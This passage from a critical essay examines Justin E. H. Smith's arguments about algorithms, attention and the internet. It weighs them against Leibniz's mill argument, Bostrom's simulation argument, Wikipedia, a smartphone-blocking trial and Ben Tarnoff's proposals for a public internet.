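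Even if true, the theory would not justify the Spotify listener's self-image either. A person's brain might work by computation, but their purchase history could still show none of their reasons for loving Burroughs. Smith could therefore stop opposing the theory and keep most of his complaint about recommenders.

Smith looks to Leibniz for a model of a better relationship with machines. Leibniz called his calculating machine a "reckoning engine". He also knew how to write information in zeros and ones, so a similar machine might in principle process concepts as well as numbers. In Smith's paraphrase, Leibniz asked why rational spirits made in God's image should waste their time on long division. Machines would do the calculating and leave people free to think about morality and metaphysics. But Leibniz also hoped that two empires on the verge of war could enter their positions into a machine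 and learn which was right. Machines would then do some of the moral thinking too, which makes Leibniz an awkward authority to cite for a firm distinction between calculating and thinking.

Leibniz's mill argument is a more direct attack on the idea that the mind is a machine. As Porter explains it, Leibniz asks us to imagine the mind enlarged to the size of a mill, so that we could walk inside and examine it. Even then, Leibniz says, "we will never find anything to explain a perception". Smith takes this to discredit the view that the brain is mechanical.

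Philosophers still dispute Leibniz's mill argument. A visitor to a chess computer the size of a mill would see only switches opening and closing, and nothing that looked like a plan to take the queen, yet the computer would be playing chess. The visitor would need to know how the parts work together, and the same may be true of perception. A defender of Leibniz can reply that understanding the switches fully explains the chess, whereas a complete account of the brain might still leave open why seeing red feels like anything. The argument concerns perception rather than taste, so software might predict every song a person will choose, whether or not any mechanism can explain how the music sounds to them.

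### Bostrom, Musk and the simulated universe

Smith's favourite example of people mistaking a device for reality is the idea that we live in a computer simulation. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for taking this seriously, and Elon Musk popularised it. In *We Are Not Living in a 'Video Game Simulation'*, an essay for the magazine Berfrois, Smith says that people listen to Musk on the subject because he is rich. Smith asks whether it wouldn't be a "remarkable coincidence" to be alive just when technology reveals what reality is, and when that technology resembles the games of Musk's childhood.

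This is effective against Musk, but Bostrom's argument depends on counting minds, not on any likeness to video games. Suppose advanced civilisations create a thousand simulated minds like ours for every unsimulated one. Then 1,000 out of every 1,001 such minds are simulated, and we have no obvious reason to think we are the exception. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost never become able to run such simulations, those that can almost never do so, or we are almost certainly in one. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, he points out that a person can accept this argument and still reject the idea that we are simulated. He gives that idea a "substantial probability" and tends to avoid naming a figure, though Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites Bostrom's estimate of around 20 percent.

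Smith also objects that evolution has no tendency to produce toolmakers. Intelligent eels on another planet might compose music with electric currents and never build anything. Even if he is right, this does little harm to Bostrom's argument, which needs only one species that builds computers, and ours already does. Smith's other objection is that nobody knows what consciousness is, so nobody can assume that simulated characters would have it. This is much stronger, because Bostrom's argument fails if computers can't produce conscious minds. Bostrom states his assumption that they can, but he doesn't prove it. The dispute therefore depends on whether a mind could be a program, which neither the mill argument nor the history of stoves and mirrors has settled.

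### What Smith has said about language models

In 2019 Smith wrote that people could usually tell a bot's tweets from a human's "with a bit of effort". Chatbots now imitate human thoughts and feelings so well that, as Scientific American reports, philosophers and policy makers are investigating whether they might be conscious.

He extended his charge to this technology in The Hinternet's *"AGI" Is Impossible* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Smith argued that this definition leaves out most of what people do, even when they talk. He imagined five-year-old twins who call cows "bows" to see what happens to their mother's face. They are playing with someone they love, and the information in the word hardly matters. Although he had written *You Are Not An Algorithm*, he accepted that living systems "could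 well be but one kind of information system". But he warned that a generation is growing up believing that machines can, or soon will, do everything people do. He said this "proves" that they have accepted "the model of themselves as essentially information systems".

Young people might believe that machines will surpass them at every task and still think that they have feelings and machines have none, so the belief doesn't prove that they see themselves as machines. Smith improved the argument within days. In *"AGI" Is Impossible: Objections and Replies*, he conceded that defenders of AGI mean a system that could learn any human task, not one that already performs them all. He located the danger instead in "overidentification with our technology", which comes from valuing in people only the things that we are building machines to do. This version is about what people value, so it doesn't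 depend on what they believe minds are made of.

Three months later he sounded far more enthusiastic. In *AI Is Making Us Smarter*, Smith-Ruiu (2025) describes the most significant cognitive revolution in the history of the species and declares, "We are the ones who are becoming superintelligent". As partial evidence he published well over 500 pages of his exchanges with two chatbots from a single month. He still thinks that machine superintelligence makes no sense apart from the people who use the machines, so he has not withdrawn the charge. But one part of it is that people who hand mental work to software will come to mistake themselves for software, and his own case counts against that, since he has handed over a great deal of mental work without making that mistake.

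## Wikipedia and a barn full of books: what Smith would keep and how he would resist

Smith does not want to abolish the internet, and his book ends by praising Wikipedia. In the last chapter he types in "Kuiper Belt", the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and the facts appear as soon as he wants them. He calls this view a "cosmic window". When Crockett remarked on the optimism of the ending, Smith said he had added the chapter as "a bit of a head-scratcher" and suggested "bittersweet" instead.

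He wrote it during the first two months of the pandemic, in a very small apartment in Brooklyn. The lockdown had cut him off from the office a fellowship had given him at the New York Public Library. He thought of Erich Auerbach, who wrote *Mimesis*, a famous study of Western literature, in exile in Istanbul during the Second World War without his own library. Smith claims no real similarity, but he too was writing about books he didn't have with him. He found Wikipedia a comfort.

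By then he had consulted the site constantly for more than a decade. Twenty years earlier, if he had wondered in the street what a quasar was, he would have dropped the question. Now he looks it up within seconds. He thinks this has made him more knowledgeable even when he is offline, though he admits it has displaced older habits and left him "extremely reliant" on what he calls a prosthesis. This reliance differs from letting Spotify determine one's taste, which he warns other people against, because Smith brings his own question to Wikipedia, whereas Spotify makes suggestions before the listener has asked for anything.

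### Why Wikipedia has not gone bad

Smith expects any well-known website to drift towards "rottenness". He told Crockett that Wikipedia has escaped this because a few simple obstacles stop people from easily vandalising it or filling it with conspiracy theories. One such obstacle, which he doesn't mention, is that the site keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can undo vandalism in seconds. He also credits a rather small group of well-meaning editors, who have made the site remarkably detailed. He likes that links can take a reader from the Kuiper Belt article to Pluto and then to Pluto's moons, and he sees in this Leibniz's idea of knowledge as "details within details within details".

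None of these features concerns money, although Smith blames money for what is wrong elsewhere on the internet. In a passage that Porchlight Books quotes, he writes that nothing "about the technology itself" seems to explain the internet's failure, and that the economic model probably does. Wikipedia is his best evidence for this, because it reaches people through the same cables and phones as Twitter but doesn't sell their attention to advertisers. Still, it is only one site, and its purpose is different from Twitter's. Its editors have to agree on a single text about Pluto. Twitter users don't have to reach any such agreement, so the site might still fill up with insults even if donations funded it.

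Wikipedia doesn't fully meet Smith's own standards. A reader who jumps from quasars to milk proteins is not paying sustained attention to anything. A small group of editors also decides what billions of people can read on the site, which fits poorly with the maxim he borrows from Walzer, that what touches all should be decided by all. Anyone may join the editors, but few people do. Smith seems willing to accept rule by a few if they mean well and don't profit from the reader's time.

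### Whales, spiders and phones

Smith also defends the internet by comparing it with how other species communicate. Australian Book Review's *Hope in affliction* lists some of his examples, including humpback whales whose clicks carry across an ocean, elephants that signal by stamping, and fungi whose filaments connect the roots of trees. He told Crockett that species throughout nature tend to develop ways to keep in touch at a distance, and that humans lagged behind until the past few centuries. He therefore describes the internet as a "living system" and an outgrowth of what our species does anyway.

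Because animals signalled over long distances before anyone sold advertising, Smith can argue that the fault lies in how we use the technology and pay for it, not in connecting people. But signalling can be natural and still do harm. Some female fireflies, for example, copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that answer.

Porter has a different objection. Whales click with valves in their own bodies and spiders spin with their spinnerets, but people tweet with phones, which are not part of their bodies. The urge to tweet may be natural, he writes, but "the capacity to tweet is not". Porter offers this as a quibble, not a refutation, but it identifies the differences that matter most to Smith's own critique. Unlike a spinneret, the platform people tweet on belongs to a company, which can redesign it overnight to keep them tweeting for longer and collect data on every tweet.

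Smith could accept the whole objection and lose very little, because none of his charges against the internet depends on whales. The comparison mainly helps him reject the label of Luddite, which he does by pointing to positions between "everything's great" and a return to life before computers. Wikipedia is a more direct example of the same point. The comparison also can't explain why the internet got worse, since whales clicked both before and after 2011. Eby complains in The Nation that Smith looks to nature and old philosophy with the aim of "figuring out what went wrong", and on this point the complaint is fair.

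### What he tells people to do

Smith's advice changes from text to text. In "It's All Over" he told readers of The Point that going off the grid "changes nothing", and he wondered whether silence might be the only fitting response. He expected many people to keep making things anyway, without believing their work could influence the world. Creative work would become "a simple act of faith", which people must do "because it is absurd", a phrase he adapts from the early Christian writer Tertullian.

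In *You Are Not An Algorithm*, from the same year, Smith tells people to put their own tastes and opinions first, form them away from the machines, and stop comparing themselves to algorithms. He says anyone can do this at any time, though the companies "will not like this". He doesn't promise total autonomy, because other forces always act on people too.

By 2022 he was telling Crockett that blaming the problem on weak character was a cop-out. He objected to companies structuring people's lives, but he thought a government seizure of social media would also be "terrible". He saw the United States and China moving towards the same system under very different laws. He had no policy solutions and called himself mostly a "via negativa" thinker, one who says what is wrong but not what should replace it.

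Smith was gloomier the next year. In The Irish Times' *The dark side of the internet* (2023), he compared the move from websites to social media feeds on phones to "switching from cocaine to crack". He thought people had nowhere offline to gather in good faith and find out how much they agree on. He also imagined that a person's metrics might one day replace their bank balance as the measure of wealth. When asked where the internet was taking us, he proposed no way of changing course.

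Most of this advice is consistent if Smith is answering two questions, one about a person and one about the system. Someone who reads for a month without looking at a feed may recover their own judgement without changing Twitter, just as a smoker can quit without changing the tobacco industry. On this reading, Smith can call the problem too big for individuals to solve and still tell them to step away.

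Other parts of the advice are harder to reconcile. If platforms are as addictive as Smith says, many people can't simply step away at any time. People also lose more by stepping away in politics than in music. A listener can find songs elsewhere, but Smith believes that citizens have no other public space in which to reach one another. He rejects a role for the state too quickly as well. In the book he compares social media to running water and complains that they are outside democratic control, yet in the interview he treats recognising them as a public utility and seizing them as part of the same terrible extreme. Governments regulate privately owned water companies without seizing them, and Smith gives no reason why they couldn't do the same with platforms.

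### The barn

To show what people gain away from the machines, Smith describes a barn behind his childhood home. It had once held chickens for his grandfather's egg business, and at some point somebody dumped several thousand books on the floor, many of them covered in droppings. Smith took whatever caught his eye and was not too filthy. His first library included the minutes of a 1971 meeting of the National Transportation Safety Board, a 1969 yearbook of West German forestry, westerns by Louis L'Amour and large-print editions of the Brontë sisters. He couldn't pick books that were not there, he writes, "but it was an exercise of freedom to go and do the picking".

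He adds that no machine could have paired the forestry yearbook with L'Amour unless it was malfunctioning. That is wrong, because a programmer could have software draw twenty books at random from a catalogue of 5,000, and in time it would offer both. Spotify could likewise make every fifth song random.

Smith's essay suggests a reply. He presents chance as just another way of "being knocked around" and calls the picking free. Software that plays a random song still chooses for the listener, but if it displays twenty random books and waits, the boy picks much as he did in the barn. This reply preserves the value of picking but requires giving up the claim that people have to leave the machines to do it.

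A Spotify user who rejects nineteen suggestions and plays the twentieth has also picked something, so picking can't be the whole answer either. The barn also differed in what happened after each choice. When Smith took a western, the heap did not rearrange itself to put more westerns on top, and nobody made money by keeping him there. Wikipedia is similar. Its editors link articles on related subjects, so in that respect its links are closer to "You may also like" than to a heap of books. But the reader decides which link to follow, and the article doesn't change to suit what they clicked before. A better principle for Smith than randomness is that people form their tastes more freely when whatever they choose from doesn't adjust itself to hold their attention.

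### What happens when people go offline

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, tested a partial break from the internet. They recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to start immediately and the rest to start after two weeks of normal phone use.

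The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute task in which people press a key when they see a city and hold back when they see a mountain, which appears one time in ten. Scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations after the block, about as much as ten years of age-related decline. Mental health improved by 0.56 and a measure of wellbeing by 0.45. Each figure is the average change divided by how much the changes varied between people, so these results are not directly comparable with those from the Twitter experiments. Participants also reported spending more time on offline activities such as seeing people, exercising and reading books.

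This result bears more directly on Smith's claim about attention than the research on feeds does, because the researchers measured concentration itself. Of his complaints, it best supports the one about the single device. The app blocked maps and banking along with Twitter, and it left Twitter available on a laptop, so the trial can't show whether ranked feeds caused the harm. Changes in sleep, self-control, social connection and the use of time helped explain the gains in wellbeing, but none of them explained the gain in attention. The attention test was also a five-minute key-pressing task, which is very different from finishing a novel.

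The participants knew what the study was about, and 83 percent were clearly motivated to use their phones less. People who hope to feel better may say that they do, and may also try harder at an attention task. Castelo and colleagues report that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three main outcomes. But in the group that had not yet started blocking, 47 percent improved on wellbeing, 52 percent on mental health and 46 percent on attention. If those three results were unrelated, about 86 percent of people would have improved on at least one by ordinary fluctuation. The real figure is probably lower, because wellbeing and mental health tend to rise and fall together. Even so, the 91 percent is much less impressive than it looks, and the average differences between the groups are better evidence.

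The trial also shows how hard it is to recover one's subjectivity "at any time". Only 266 of the 467 people set up the block, and only 119, about a quarter, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. In the group that started first, daily phone use fell from 314 minutes to 161, then rose to 265 in the two weeks after the block ended. Addiction may partly explain this, but some people presumably just needed a map or a train ticket. Smith's point about the single device would explain the failures in both cases.

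Cutting down on smartphone use may work better than giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a seven-day German trial that randomly assigned people to give up their smartphones, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both changes raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the effects were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. The participants estimated their own phone use, which people do badly. Even so, the result supports Smith's advice to step away while forming a taste or an opinion more than it supports the retreat to handmade paper that he mocked.

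People could also withdraw together. In McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, Adrian Ward, who worked on the American and Canadian trial, suggests that employers might offer blocking apps and let workers vote on using them. If everyone leaves a group chat for the afternoon, nobody misses messages the way a person who left alone would. Smith addresses his advice to individual readers and doesn't consider this possibility.

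### Tarnoff's public internet

*Where the internet went wrong* (Davies, 2022) reviews Smith's book alongside Ben Tarnoff's *Internet for the People*, which proposes the kind of remedy Smith declines to give. Tarnoff starts from the early 1990s, when the internet still ran through non-profit regional networks under the National Science Foundation, an American government agency. The government then let private companies take over the cables and routers, and privatisation later spread to the services people use. Tarnoff calls sites such as Facebook and Amazon "online malls" because their owners design them to make money from their visitors.

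He has little hope that competition law or appeals to social responsibility will improve the malls, so he wants to abolish them. He imagines replacing them with small community networks, public and municipal bodies that look after data, and cooperatives that could take over from companies like Uber. One of his models is the Greater London Council of the 1980s, which set up five "Technology Networks" to give Londoners a say in the design of technology. He asks why there could not be "millions of social media communities", each with its own rules.

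Tarnoff's plan addresses the cause Smith identifies, since a cooperative has no outside shareholders who gain when its members stay up scrolling. It also largely avoids Smith's objection to state seizure, because no single government would own the whole. But changing the owner removes only one motive for capturing attention and leaves the tools for doing it in place. Members might still vote for a feed that ranks insults first or a counter that displays likes.

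Davies also argues that a million small networks may be less useful than one large one, because people go where other people already are. eBay, for example, is useful because the other buyers and sellers are there. Davies adds that public ownership doesn't prevent surveillance. The American military paid for the original public internet, and China's social credit system shows that a state can use the methods of platforms for its own ends. Davies concludes that even a democratic internet would need limits on what its members could vote for, which leads back to ordinary liberal regulation.

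He also finds it curious that Tarnoff almost ignores Wikipedia, which is large, centralised and non-profit. Smith praises the site at length but doesn't treat it as a model, although it is just the kind of service that his rejection of both companies and the state allows. Social media could not simply copy it, because the small group of editors who can settle an article on Pluto could hardly do the same for the conversations of a billion people. Still, Wikipedia shows that a service can be very big without the business model Smith attacks.

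People are still debating whether to leave the internet or rebuild it. In *When, How, and Why to Abandon the Internet*, Hendrix and Rand (2026) take up the question of a conference at Georgetown's law school that October, whether it might make sense to abandon the internet altogether. They discuss both logging off and rebuilding the network on public infrastructure, and link "de-privatization" to Tarnoff's book. They also mention retreating to smaller or more private spaces, such as group chats and closed networks. Smith has come closest to this last option in his own life.

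### Smith on Substack

In the book, Smith predicted that "whatever new sanctuaries we might yet hope to build" would probably come through the internet too. He had already started building one in September 2020, when he opened an account on Substack, a commercial platform where writers publish newsletters and can charge for subscriptions. In *The Substack Age*, Smith-Ruiu (2025) calls this "probably the most consequential decision I ever made". He credits it with his book deals and screenwriting, and above all with letting him finally speak in his own voice.

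The Hinternet has since grown from a newsletter into a mixture of magazine and art project that would be hard to fit into a familiar category. Its *Masthead* names three managing editors, lists Pliny the Elder among the "eternal editors", and describes The Hinternet as "a fictional publication".

Smith continued his work on attention in 2023, when he and the historian D. Graham Burnett published *Scenes of Attention*, a collection of essays by philosophers, historians, anthropologists and literary scholars, according to BSLS's *Burnett, D. Graham and Justin E. H. Smith (eds), Scenes of Attention* (2024). Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Scenes of Attention* describes the book as helping to defend people's freedom to attend and the "forms of life" on which that freedom rests. The phrase suggests that attention depends on shared habits and institutions as well as willpower. Smith's instructions to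 the solitary reader do not fully account for these shared conditions.

His tone about writing online has changed more than his politics. In 2019 he expected writers to learn from metrics that their creative choices "change nothing". In 2025 he wrote that "in the Substack Age, you really can do whatever you want", and he compared people loyal to the old ways of publishing to supporters of a fallen monarchy. He still offers no plan for Facebook or Twitter. He once recommended stepping away, but now, by his own example, he recommends finding a better platform and making something on it.

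Substack is a reasonable choice by Smith's standards, because subscribers pay for the writing and the writer doesn't need to keep them scrolling. But a company owns it, and its users have no more democratic control over it than Twitter's users have over Twitter. Smith also had a professorship and several published books when he started there. A beginner can also write whatever they want on Substack, but may have much more trouble finding readers.
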